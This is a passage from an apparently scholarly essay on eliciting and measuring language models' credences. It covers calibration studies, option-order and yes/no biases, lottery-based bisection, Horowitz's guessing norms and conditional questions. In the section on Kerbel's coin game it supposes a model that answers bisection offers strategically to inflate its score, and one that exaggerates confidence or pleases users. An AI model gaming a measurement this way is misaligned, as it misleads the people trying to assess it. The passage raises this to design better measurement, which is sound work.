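We have some reason to expect b to be near 1 in a base model, which is trained to predict text but not yet turned into an assistant. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure confidence by sampling answers at temperature 1, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the share of the largest group. If a model's confidence is 70% on a set of questions but it gets only 60% of them right, it could predict its training text better by shifting some probability away from its most likely answers. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should already have made such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts to write. They prove only parts of this argument, but it fits their experiments. On four sets of questions, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion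 parameters, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Models tuned to follow instructions were not reliably well calibrated with or without reasoning.

This partly answers Keeling and Street's complaint that nobody has explained why the spread of a model's answers should reflect its credence. But Nakkiran and colleagues explain only why the frequencies are calibrated, and a model could be calibrated without having credences. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that base models have beliefs, because training aims only to make them predict text. They find beliefs more plausible in models that developers then train for truthfulness. If they are right, the frequencies are best calibrated in the models least likely to have credences.

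Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers they want. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn nothing, a model with a well-calibrated credence of 0.7 in "yes" earns 0.7 on average by always saying "yes", but only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by sampling in proportion to its credence. The reward therefore pushes b upwards. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, lacks this incentive. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives some support for this contrast. It reports that, in a small Qwen3 model whose last training step had been reinforcement learning, further supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration, while more reinforcement learning did not.

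Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the combined effect of this later training in six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They gave the models four-option questions from MMLU, a standard test of factual knowledge, and read the probabilities of the four answer letters. They defined calibration error as the average gap between the probability a model assigns to its answers and the share of those answers that are right. It averaged 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned versions, and rose to 0.22 when the question came in the chat format that users normally see. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points over the same steps.

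We can't tell from a calibration error whether a model's credences changed or only its sharpness. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in each of its answers and gets 70% right, so its credences are calibrated. With a = 0 and b = 4, it would give those answers a probability of 0.97 and look badly overconfident. A model with b = 1 that had a credence of 0.97 in each answer, and also got 70% right, would look the same.

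Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with an answer, either as the model's own earlier message or as the user's, and asked whether the answer was correct. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "true", a method Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. On average, this probability was 16 percentage points higher when the same answer appeared to be the model's own, and in the smaller Gemma 3 model it was 31 points higher. Presenting every answer as the user's brought the confidence closer to the truth, but that doesn't establish that this version shows the model's real credence.

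### Reasoning that settles the answer first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the probability of the answer token much less informative about their credence. If the reasoning ends with "so it will probably rain", the answer token will almost certainly be "yes", however uncertain the model was when it started.

Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning runs conclude that it will rain, after which the probability of a final "yes" is 0.99. The other 30% conclude that it will stay dry, after which the probability of "yes" is 0.01. The frequency of "yes" over many complete runs is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. Repeated sampling captures the variation between runs that the token probability from a single run misses, but converting 0.70 into a credence still requires a and b.

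Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found this pattern in models that answer questions about images. They scored several measures of confidence by how well each ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. These are their results for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on visual mathematics problems:

| | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
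|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Score of the answer's probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Score of the yes-no ratio ("Is the above answer correct?") | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Score of agreement among 10 samples | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

As the model became more accurate, the probability of its answer went from fairly informative to almost useless, while agreement among samples became more informative. Reasoning didn't always make agreement more informative. In identifying cat and dog breeds, the score for agreement fell from 0.525 to 0.264 with prompted reasoning.

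To check that the reasoning text was responsible, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 cases from another set of questions in which the final answer already appeared in the reasoning. They blanked out every mention of the answer and recalculated its probability. The probability's score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised the score only to 0.210.

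The answer often becomes fixed long before the reasoning ends. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that in five reasoning models, 41–52% of the reasoning came after the model had first reached its final answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that a single sentence usually moves the model from no clear answer to its final one. This often happened after 13–23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model, and after 43–68% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. An observer could ask for an answer before any reasoning, but that would measure the model's credence before it thought about the question, which may be quite different from its credence afterward.

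### Option order and labels

A model can be biased toward the word "yes", a letter such as A, or a position in the list. Researchers have studied these biases mostly on multiple-choice tests. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues attributed much of the effect to the letters themselves, and *GYROval* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether letters or positions matter more. It also cites a preference for A across 43 models that persisted when the options were in random order.

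*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives a simple example. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the four options reordered so that each appeared once under each letter. The model picked A every time, which was right only when A was "heat". When "heat" was at B, C or D, its probability was 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 respectively, and the option at A got the rest. Someone who saw only the order with "heat" at A might have concluded that the model was confident about radiators.

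Ok and colleagues did the same with 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. They call a question "flipping" if the chosen option changes with the order of the options. Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. In a typical case, a randomly picked flipping question had a smaller gap between those two probabilities than a randomly picked stable question about 85% of the time.

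The response model predicts this pattern. Suppose that a model always gives its most probable answer to a question with two options, that b = 4, and that a is 1 in favour of whichever option comes first. The model then picks "rain" if its credence in rain is above 0.44 when "rain" comes first, or above 0.56 when "rain" comes second. Reversing the order therefore changes the answer only if the credence is between 0.44 and 0.56. For an observer who knows a and b, such a change narrows the identified set far more than a consistent pair of answers would.

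Random sampling can also make answers change, so a fair test has to compare reordering with plain repetition. Ok and colleagues did this for three of OpenAI's 2026 models on 535 questions:

| Model | Answers that changed on repeating the question | Answers that changed on reordering the options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

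The difference was larger than chance could easily explain only for Luna, so order may matter little in some current models on questions of this kind. But these are factual questions with known answers, and order would have more chance to matter in a test using questions on which the model's credences were close to even.

One can measure bias more directly with options that should seem equally likely. Their logits are then 0, so b drops out, and any preference between the options must come from bias. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) told models that options A, B, C and D were equally likely, then had them complete a sentence about a person choosing among the four at random. Each of 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier, gave one letter a probability of at least 0.57 instead of 0.25, and one gave 0.90. A sceptic could reply that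 such a model is predicting how stories about random choices usually continue, and isn't expressing a credence about this one.

For yes/no questions, Bhatt and Ivanova found a moderate bias towards "no" across 12 open models, on sets where "yes" was right half the time. On one set of simple reading questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave one of the two answers 91% of the time. To correct for this, Bhatt and Ivanova averaged the log-probability of each answer over 100 questions with known answers, then subtracted these averages from the log-probabilities on all the other questions. This amounts to estimating *a* and removing it, provided that the model's credences on the 100 questions lean neither way on average. Accuracy on the reading questions rose from 59% to 88%.

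When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction estimated on one model or prompt format to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. The figure was 22% between sets of questions. So a isn't a fixed trait of a model that an observer can measure once and reuse. Training also changes it. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained on two-option questions went on to favour A and B when they had ten options.

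Larger and instruction-tuned models generally showed less bias in Bhatt and Ivanova's experiments, but this could reflect a larger *b* rather than a smaller *a*. A model is equally likely to say "yes" and "no" when the logit of its credence is −*a*/*b*. If *a* = 1, that credence is 0.27 when *b* = 1 and 0.44 when *b* = 4. A larger *b* can therefore make the mix of answers more even without any change in *a*.

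### What the remedies remove

With two options, an observer can cancel a preference for a letter or position by asking the question in both orders and averaging each option's logits. The bias adds a in one order and subtracts a in the other, so the average is b logit(credence). Averaging the two frequencies instead gives a slightly different number, because the logit isn't a linear function of the probability.

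With four options, reversing the list only partly corrects for a model's preference among the letters. It puts each option at both A and D, or at both B and C, so a preference for A over D cancels but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains. Ok and colleagues found that combining each order with its reversal removed about a third of the flips. Dividing out an estimate of how much the model favours each letter removed almost none, but it spread the answers that still flipped more evenly over the letters. Each method alone reduced how much accuracy depended on the right answer's position from about 17 percentage points to between 8 and 10, and using both reduced it to about 5.

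Reversal also made some models settle on wrong answers. In nine out of ten such cases, the model had already picked the wrong option most often, so the effect matters less for measuring credence than for measuring accuracy.

Trying every position takes more queries. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes work by Zhang and colleagues that needed 20 queries for each 20-option question. Trying every position and correcting for the labels reduced the share of flips from 0.33 to between 0.14 and 0.18. For services that return only text, *GYROval* calls reordering the only workable remedy, since telling a model that the order is random doesn't eliminate the bias.

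Reordering doesn't remove a preference for the word "yes". To measure that preference, an observer can also ask the negated question, "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" Suppose a model's credence in rain is 0.57, with a = 1 and b = 4. It answers "yes" to the question about rain 90% of the time and "yes" to the question about dry weather 45% of the time. The logits of these rates are 2.20 and −0.20. Half their sum is 1, which is a, and half their difference is 1.20, which is b logit(credence).

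This calculation assumes that the model's credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1, and that its bias is the same for both questions. Hofweber and colleagues treat the first assumption as a norm of rationality that a model may violate. If a model says "yes" to both questions 90% of the time, those answers alone don't reveal whether it has a credence of 0.5 in each claim and a strong bias towards "yes", or no bias and incoherent credences of 0.9 in both. The second assumption is also doubtful, because Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections rarely carried over from one prompt format to another.

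Averaging answers over several wordings of the same question tends to reduce biases specific to one wording. It doesn't remove a bias that all the wordings share, and if a rewording changes the question's meaning, its answers measure a different credence.

None of these remedies changes b. In the example with the negated question, the observer has removed the bias completely and knows that b logit(credence) is 1.20, so the credence is 0.77 if b is 1 and 0.57 if b is 4. To tell which is right, the observer needs to see how the same model answers when its credence is known, or to estimate a and b jointly from its answers to many questions.

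## Comparing a claim with events of known chance

An observer has good reason to know a model's credence about a lottery draw in advance. Suppose a box holds tickets numbered 1 to 100 and someone will draw one at random. A model that understands this should have a credence of 0.7 that the number will be 70 or lower. The observer can use the draw as a reference event and ask the model to choose between "it will rain tomorrow" and "the number drawn will be 70 or lower". A truth-seeking model with a credence of 0.8 in rain picks rain, and one with a credence of 0.6 picks the statement about the draw. This question distinguishes the two models, which would give the same answer if asked only whether it will rain.

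### Narrowing the range

The observer can then change the number of winning tickets, raising it when the model picks rain and lowering it when the model picks the draw. With a credence of 0.80 in rain, a noiseless model would answer like this:

| Winning tickets out of 100 | Model's choice | Credences still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Rain | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 75 | Rain | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| 88 | Draw | 0.75 to 0.88 |
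| 81 | Draw | 0.75 to 0.81 |
| 78 | Rain | 0.78 to 0.81 |

This method is called bisection. Each offer is near the middle of the remaining range, so each noiseless answer roughly halves the identified set. Five answers shrink its width from 1 to 0.03. For more precision, the observer needs more tickets as well as more questions. With 1,000 tickets, ten answers locate the credence to about one thousandth.

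Raising the number of tickets by one each time would find the same switch point, the number at which the model's choice changes, but would take about 80 questions. At exactly 80 tickets, the model may pick either option.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) estimates the probability a model attaches to an uncertain phrase by having it choose between two chances of winning $100, one stated as a percentage and the other described by the phrase. Because the prize is the same, the choice shouldn't depend on how much the model values money, as it might in a bet with unequal stakes. The model is instructed to answer only K for the known chance or U for the uncertain one, without reasoning. K comes first, so a preference for that label or position would shift the percentage at which the model switches options.

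### What noise does

For a noisy model, we can extend the response model for yes/no answers to comparisons:

logit Pr(choosing the claim) = a + b × [logit(credence) − logit(chance)].

Here a is a bias towards the claim and b is again the sharpness. If a = 0, the model picks each option half the time when the chance equals its credence, whatever the value of b. The observer can therefore find the credence without knowing b, which repeating a yes/no question doesn't allow. This table shows how often a model with a credence of 0.8 in rain would pick rain at two levels of sharpness:

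| Winning tickets | Picks rain if b = 1 | Picks rain if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 99.6% |
| 70 | 63% | 90% |
| 75 | 57% | 76% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 85 | 41% | 20% |
| 90 | 31% | 4% |

The columns cross one half at the same place, and how steeply they fall shows the sharpness b. An observer who has measured b this way could also use it to interpret the model's yes/no answers, if b is the same for both kinds of question.

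Simple bisection handles noise badly because it never rechecks an earlier answer. If the model picks the draw at 75 tickets, every later offer is below 75, and the final range can't contain 0.80. With b = 4, the model makes this mistake 24% of the time. The chance that all five answers match the noiseless ones is also only about 24%, mostly because the last two offers, 81 and 78, are close to the switch point. A mistake on either of those two offers makes the estimate only slightly wrong.

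The observer can repeat each comparison in separate conversations and follow the majority. With b = 4 and 25 repetitions, the majority is right more than 99% of the time at 75 tickets, but only about three quarters of the time at 81. It is more efficient to spread the questions over many offers and fit a curve to the frequencies. The estimated credence is the point where the curve crosses one half. If the model's settings make it give the same answer every time, repeating the question adds no information, and the observer has to vary the wording or read the token probabilities.

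An adaptive method uses each answer to adjust the probabilities of different credences, without ruling any out. Suppose every credence is equally likely at first and each answer has an 80% chance of being right. After the model picks rain at 50 tickets, the observer gives 80% probability to credences above 0.5 and 20% to those below. The median is now 0.69, so the next offer is 69 tickets instead of 75. If the model then keeps choosing the draw, the estimate can fall below 0.5. A realistic version would also allow for more mistakes near the switch point.

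A preference for whichever option comes first also shifts the switch point. With b = 4 and a bias of 1 towards the first option, the model with a credence of 0.8 switches at 84 tickets when rain comes first and at 76 when the draw comes first. Averaging the logits of the two switch points and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.80.

### Why guesses need a rich supply of comparisons

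Horowitz explains what a guesser needs before guesses can determine numerical credences. She imagines that you are about to take an exam with one question, which asks you to choose between two claims. You don't know which claims they will be, but you may choose any set of credences to base your answer on. Your own credences seem a good choice, but any others that rank all the claims in the same order would give the same answers.

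Your own credences are uniquely best only under a further assumption, which Horowitz calls richness. It requires that, for every number from 0 to 1, you have exactly that credence in some claim. If your credence in rain is 0.8 but you answer as if it were 0.6, richness means that you have a credence of 0.7 in some other claim. You would then pick that claim over rain, even though you think rain is more likely. Horowitz admits that richness is a very strong assumption, but points out that philosophers who define credences by betting behaviour make similar ones.

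Events with known chances can supply the missing claims if the guesser follows the Principal Principle, the norm of matching credences to known chances. Horowitz suggests that a rational person might have to allow for a factory that can make coins of any weighting. Under the Principal Principle, this person would then have credences of every size. Measurement requires fewer claims, and a lottery with 100 tickets is enough to locate a credence to within a hundredth.

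The lottery also distinguishes Tim from Jim, who have credences of 0.8 and 0.6 in rain and no opinions about anything else. Horowitz supposes that each also becomes 0.7 confident that one of the first seven tickets will win a ten-ticket lottery. Tim now guesses rain when the choice is between rain and a win for one of those seven tickets, while Jim guesses the tickets.

Horowitz mentions another approach, from the statistician Leonard Savage, for anyone who doubts that credences should follow stated chances. Suppose you are more confident of rain tomorrow than of a dry Monday. Savage would combine the less likely claim with an unlikely series of coin flips, as in "Monday will be dry, or three fair coins will all land heads", and compare the result with rain tomorrow. If your credence in a dry Monday is 0.6, and you think the flips have nothing to do with the weather, your credence in the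 combined claim is 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.65. Longer series allow finer comparisons. To turn these comparisons into numbers, an observer still has to assume that you find all series of the same length equally likely.

Some philosophers, called comparativists, think that a credence is only a place in a ranking. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield adopt this view in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, and deny that there is anything "0.69-ish" about a degree of confidence apart from its relation to others. A ranking fixes a single set of numbers if it satisfies some basic axioms, covers every pair of claims, and is "superfine". A ranking is superfine if, for any claim you consider more likely than a contradiction, you can divide all the possibilities into pieces that are each less likely than that claim. The outcomes of a long series of coin flips can provide such pieces.

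According to comparativists, Tim and Jim are in the same state before they hear of the lottery, since both think only that rain is more likely than no rain. Asking them about the lottery would then create new credences instead of revealing ones they already had. Similarly, a language model's answer may not reveal an existing credence if nothing in the model determined how the claim compares with a 70% chance before the question was asked.

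If a ranking leaves some pairs undecided, Builes and colleagues represent the person's credence by a set of numbers. Someone whose credence in rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 may guess either way when asked to choose between rain and heads on a fair coin. Similarly, a model whose credence in rain ranges from 0.70 to 0.85 should pick rain over a draw in which 60 of 100 tickets win, and should pick the draw if 90 tickets win, but may pick either if 75 win.

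In an experiment, this could look much like noise. But noise in the response model makes each extra ticket lower the frequency of "rain", whereas a language model with a wide range has no reason to answer differently at 72 and 83 tickets. A flat stretch in the frequencies would therefore suggest an imprecise credence, but only weakly, because the rule for guessing doesn't determine how often a language model picks each permitted option.

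### Kerbel's coin game

Horowitz describes a guessing game by Kerbel (2024). Susan has a credence of 0.8 in a true claim, and Matthew has a credence of 0.6 in it. Each has to guess either the claim or that a coin will land heads, and both know the coin has a 70% chance of heads. A true guess scores a point. Susan guesses the claim and Matthew guesses heads. Both score if the coin lands heads, and only Susan scores if it lands tails, so Matthew can never beat her.

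Kerbel shows that Susan should also expect to do better when the coin's bias is arbitrary. Kerbel uses the game to explain why a higher credence in a truth is more accurate, but it also shows why a truth-seeking guesser should answer from its real credence.

Suppose the chance of heads, r, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the guesser learns r before choosing. The guesser's real credence in the claim is p, but it chooses as if its credence were c. It therefore picks the claim when r is below c and heads when r is above c:

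- The chance that r is below c is c. The guesser then picks the claim, which it expects to be true with probability p. This contributes pc to its expected score.
- When r is above c, the guesser picks heads, which is true with probability r. Adding up r over the values from c to 1 gives (1 − c²)/2.

The expected chance of a true guess is

pc + (1 − c²)/2.

The slope of this expression with respect to c is p − c, which is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it. The guesser therefore does best with c = p. We can also write the expression as

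(1 + p²)/2 − (c − p)²/2,

so answering from the wrong credence costs half the square of the error.

A guesser with a real credence of 0.8 expects to be right 82% of the time if it answers from that credence, and 81.5% of the time if it answers as if its credence were 0.9. The mistake matters only when r is between 0.8 and 0.9, which happens for a tenth of coins. The guesser then picks the claim, which has an 80% chance of being true, instead of heads, which has an average chance of 85%. So the true credence gives the best score, but small exaggerations lower the score very little. A model that benefits in some other way from sounding confident could easily have reason to exaggerate.

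Horowitz reports that Kerbel extends the game into a strictly proper scoring rule, under which only your real credence maximises your expected score.

Bisection can lose this property because the model's answers affect later offers. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in rain, can predict how its answers will change the offers, and maximizes the expected number of true answers out of five. If it answers honestly, that number is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.88 + 0.81 + 0.8 = 4.09. But if it picks rain at 88 tickets, the next offer is 94, and after it picks the draw there, the last is 91. The expected number is then 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.94 + 0.91 = 4.25, and the observer wrongly concludes that the model's credence is between 0.88 and 0.91. The observer can remove this incentive by choosing the offers at random in advance. Asking in separate conversations also helps, if the model treats each question on its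 own.

The comparison must be with a real chance for the honest answer to be best. Horowitz considers a guesser with a credence of 0.8 in a claim P, who compares it with an arbitrary claim Q. Exactly one of the two is true. The guesser's credence in Q is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, whether or not Q is true. If the guesser chooses as if its credence in P were c, it picks P with probability c and Q with probability 1 − c. By its real credence, its chance of a true guess is

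0.8c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.6c.

This is 0.68 when c is 0.8 and 0.74 when c is 0.9. (Horowitz's draft gives 0.73 for the second figure because of an arithmetic slip.) It keeps rising, to 0.80 when c is 1. The guesser does best to pick P every time, because its credence in Q carries no information about whether Q is true. In the coin game, by contrast, a higher chance of heads makes heads a better guess.

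### Comparing claims with each other

Without a lottery or some other event of known chance, an observer can still ask a model to compare claims with each other, but noiseless answers give only a rank order. Suppose a model treats sunny, cloudy and rainy as the only possibilities for tomorrow, and ranks them in that order from most to least likely. Its credence in sun could be anything from 1/3 to 1, in cloud from 0 to 1/2, and in rain from 0 to 1/3. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) write in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* that comparisons over a finite set of possibilities "vastly" underdetermine the numbers.

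Comparisons may still be easier to make than numerical estimates. Ibeling and colleagues cite the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who thought people could realistically make comparative judgments directly, but not quantitative ones. They add that comparisons seem more reliable and more stable over time than point estimates.

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, tested whether comparisons also work better for language models. Some of these authors had earlier found that GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half the questions across 12 datasets, which made its confidence of little use for telling right answers from wrong. In the new study, a model first answered multiple-choice questions. It then saw pairs of these questions with its own answers and chose the one it was more confident it had answered correctly. The experimenters paired each question with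 up to 15 others at random.

To turn the choices into scores, they treated each question as a player in a tournament, in which it wins when the model is more confident about it. They used three rating methods:

- Elo, known from chess, gives every question the same rating at first and changes the ratings more after a surprising result.
- TrueSkill also keeps track of how uncertain each rating is.
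- Bradley-Terry fits all the results at once, using the formula Pr(i beats j) = sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of the two questions.

The experiment covered five models from 2023 and 2024 and 14 datasets, with 250 questions from each. Shrivastava and colleagues measured accuracy on the questions a model was most confident about, and averaged this over every possible cut-off. They compared the ratings with confidence that the model stated directly, and with a self-consistency method that combined 15 sampled answers and their stated confidences. These are the gains in percentage points:

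| Model | Gain over stated confidence | Gain over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The average gains were 3.5 points over stated confidence and 1.7 over self-consistency. These figures are slightly inflated because the table uses the best of three rating methods for each model, though the three gave similar results. The benefit also depended on the subject. For Llama, the measure rose from 0.356 with stated confidence to 0.454 with TrueSkill on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On a test of common sense, self-consistency scored 0.920 and the best rating method only 0.870.

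Reasoning before each comparison lowered GPT-4o's average from 87.2% to 86.8%. The model sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers. Hiding its answers and asking which question was harder lowered the average to 81.9%, so the model's confidence depended partly on the particular answer it had given. But this average was only 2.1 points below the average for stated confidence with the answers visible.

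The choices were noisy and sometimes circular, with one question beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. Without noise, no set of credences could produce such a circle, so the rating methods can only find an order that fits most of the results.

Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, so the scores can't be read as credences. If a model's credences in its answers ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, the answer with a credence of 0.70 would get a score of 0. The rescaling doesn't affect their results, which depend on the order of the scores.

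### Anchoring the scale

Adding lottery draws to the tournament would make it possible to convert scores into credences. Even without a response model, a claim that usually beats a draw with 70 winning tickets out of 100 and usually loses to one with 80 probably has a credence between 0.7 and 0.8. The wording would have to change so that the model chooses between "my answer to this question is right" and "the number drawn will be 70 or lower".

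With a response model, a few draws can anchor every claim. If the choices follow the formula for noisy comparisons with a = 0, the odds that one claim beats another are the ratio of their credal odds, raised to the power b. In Bradley-Terry, these odds are also the ratio of the two scores. Each score must therefore be

s = K × (credence / (1 − credence))^b,

where K is the same for every claim. The choices between claims determine the ratios of the scores, but not K or b.

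Suppose a draw from 100 tickets gets a score of 1 when 50 of them win and a score of 81 when 90 win. The odds in the first case are 1, so K = 1. The odds in the second are 9, so b = 2, because 9² = 81. A claim with a score of 16 then has odds of 4, or a credence of 0.80. A third draw, with 75 winning tickets, can check the method. Its odds are 3, so its score should be about 9. If the score is 20 instead, either the response model is wrong or the language model's credences about the draws differ from the stated chances.

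### Where the comparison fails

A model may prefer an event of known chance to one of unknown chance even when it considers them equally likely, as people often do. Changing the order of the options doesn't cancel this preference, because it depends on their content rather than their position. The preference appears in the response model as a negative value of a and makes the estimated credence too low.

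Comparing the draw with dry weather as well can reveal a preference for or against the draw, just as negating a question can reveal a bias towards "yes". Suppose a model switches at 73 tickets for rain and at 14 for no rain. The two numbers would add up to 100 if the model had no such preference and its credences added up to 1, but they add up to 87. If the preference is equally strong in both comparisons, half the difference between the logits of the two switch points gives the logit of the model's credence in rain. That is 1.40, or a credence of 0.80.

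An imprecise credence could produce the same two switch points. Suppose the model's credence in rain spans the range from 0.73 to 0.86, and the model picks the draw whenever either choice is permitted. It then switches at 73 tickets for rain and 14 for no rain. The observer can't tell from these answers whether the model has a credence of 0.80 and a bias, or no exact credence.

The method also fails if the model's credence in the reference event differs from the stated chance. Horowitz gives the extreme example of Lucky Matthew, who has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and knows that a coin has a 70% chance of heads. By luck, his credence in heads is 0.7 whenever the coin will land heads and 0.5 whenever it will land tails. Before a toss that lands tails, he picks the claim over heads, and an observer who trusts the Principal Principle wrongly concludes that his credence in the claim is above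 0.7.

A language model is more likely to misread the chance. If the experimenter describes it with a word such as "likely", the model may take the word to mean a different number than the experimenter does. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests this by asking models for a number between 0 and 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and comparing the answers with norms from studies of people. It also gives models numbers and asks for the matching expressions, to check whether their answers are consistent.

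Stating the number of tickets avoids the ambiguity of words, but the model might still treat the number wrongly. Comparing known chances with each other can test its arithmetic. Two fair dice have a probability of about 0.58 of adding up to 7 or more, so the model should prefer this event to a draw with 55 winning tickets, but not to one with 62. Such a check can't detect a distortion that affects all chances alike. If a model treats every 70% chance as 0.8, its credence of 0.8 in rain will look like 0.7. If it also treats every 30% chance as 0.2, the switch points for rain and no rain will still add up to 100.

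Equivalent wordings can also give different switch points. In decision tasks, Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models changed their thresholds between framings that were meant to be equivalent. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models. They also caution that a model may not answer by first forming a probability and then applying the stated rule to it. An observer should therefore describe the lottery in several ways, for example by stating how many tickets lose instead of how many win.

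Another complication is that rain and a winning ticket can both happen. Both options are then true, so the outcome can't show which was the better guess. The licensed guess is still the option with the higher credence, but "Which of these will happen?" might confuse a model or lead it to assume that only one will. Asking "Which is more likely?" avoids this, but elicits a judgment about probability instead of a guess at the truth. The experimenter can also still elicit a guess by asking which option is true, supposing that exactly one of them is.

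## How conditional questions can locate a credence

A conditional question asks for a choice under a supposition, such as "Supposing it is windy tomorrow, will it rain or stay dry?" An observer who wants a model's credence in rain could ask many such questions, each with a different supposition. Most suppositions are of little use for this, because the observer needs to know how strong each one is as evidence for or against rain.

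### Suppositions and conjunctions

By the ratio formula, the credences in rain given wind and in dry weather given wind are both fractions with the denominator Cr(wind). A guesser who obeys the formula therefore picks rain, supposing wind, exactly when it would pick "windy and rainy" over "windy and dry" with no supposition at all. In general, someone who picks A over B supposing E shows only that

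Cr(A and E) ≥ Cr(B and E).

Suppose one model has a credence of 0.3 in wind with rain and 0.1 in wind without rain. Another gives wind a very low probability, with credences of 0.003 and 0.001 in the same two claims. If asked to suppose that tomorrow will be windy and choose between rain and no rain, both models pick rain, though the second could still be almost certain that tomorrow will be dry. Similarly, someone who guesses that a green pet is a lizard rather than a cat shows only that they find a green lizard at least as likely as a green cat.

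Answers to the two forms of the question also count in the same circumstances. Horowitz counts a guess under a supposition for or against someone's accuracy only if the supposition is true. She compares a guess under a false supposition to a bet that the bookmaker calls off, not one that pays nothing. She counts a simple guess only if exactly one of the options is true. Exactly one of "windy and rainy" and "windy and dry" is true if it is windy, and neither is true otherwise, so a guess between them counts only if it is windy.

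A guesser therefore has less reason to answer carefully when the supposition is improbable. For the first model, picking rain instead of dry weather raises the chance of a true guess that counts by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. For the second, the gain is only 0.002, so even a slight preference for pleasing the user could outweigh it.

The equivalence fails when someone's credence in E is exactly 0, because both conjunctions then also have a credence of 0 and the ratio formula would require dividing by 0. A person who is certain that the moon isn't made of cheese can still say that, supposing it is, it would be more likely to smell of cheese than of roses. Ibeling and colleagues mention that some theorists, including Keynes and Rényi, treat conditional probabilities as more fundamental than unconditional ones. On such a view, a conditional question can reveal something that no question about conjunctions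 would.

The wording also has to convey the right kind of supposition. With "Suppose it turns out that the barometer has fallen", the guesser is meant to treat the fall as evidence, which makes rain more likely. With "Suppose someone had pushed the barometer's needle down", the guesser is meant to imagine a change and its effects, and the push wouldn't affect the weather. The ratio formula, and everything that depends on it, applies to the first kind. Philosophers sometimes model the second kind by imaging, which moves the probability of each possibility to the most similar possibility in which the supposition is true. Horowitz says in a footnote that she doesn't mean imaging.

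### When a direct question reveals more

Suppose a language model gives three answers:

- Supposing it is windy, it will rain.
- Supposing it isn't windy, it won't rain.
- It will be windy.

The law of total probability connects these answers to the credence in rain:

Cr(rain) = Cr(rain | wind) × Cr(wind) + Cr(rain | no wind) × Cr(no wind).

If the model aims only at truth, its credence in rain given wind is at least 0.5, its credence in rain given no wind is at most 0.5, and its credence in wind is at least 0.5. Its lowest possible credence in rain is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.25. Its credence in rain could also be arbitrarily close to 1, because the model could be almost certain of wind and certain of rain given wind. The three answers therefore allow any credence from 0.25 to 1, whereas a single "yes" to "Will it rain?" would allow only 0.5 to 1.

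The three answers wouldn't help even an observer who already had that "yes". A model could have any credence in wind from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1, and be certain that it will rain if it is windy and stay dry if it isn't. Its credence in rain would then equal its credence in wind, and it would give all four answers.

If the model instead expects rain on both suppositions, its credence in rain is an average of two numbers that are each at least 0.5, so it is also at least 0.5. The observer could have learned this from one direct question instead of two conditional ones.

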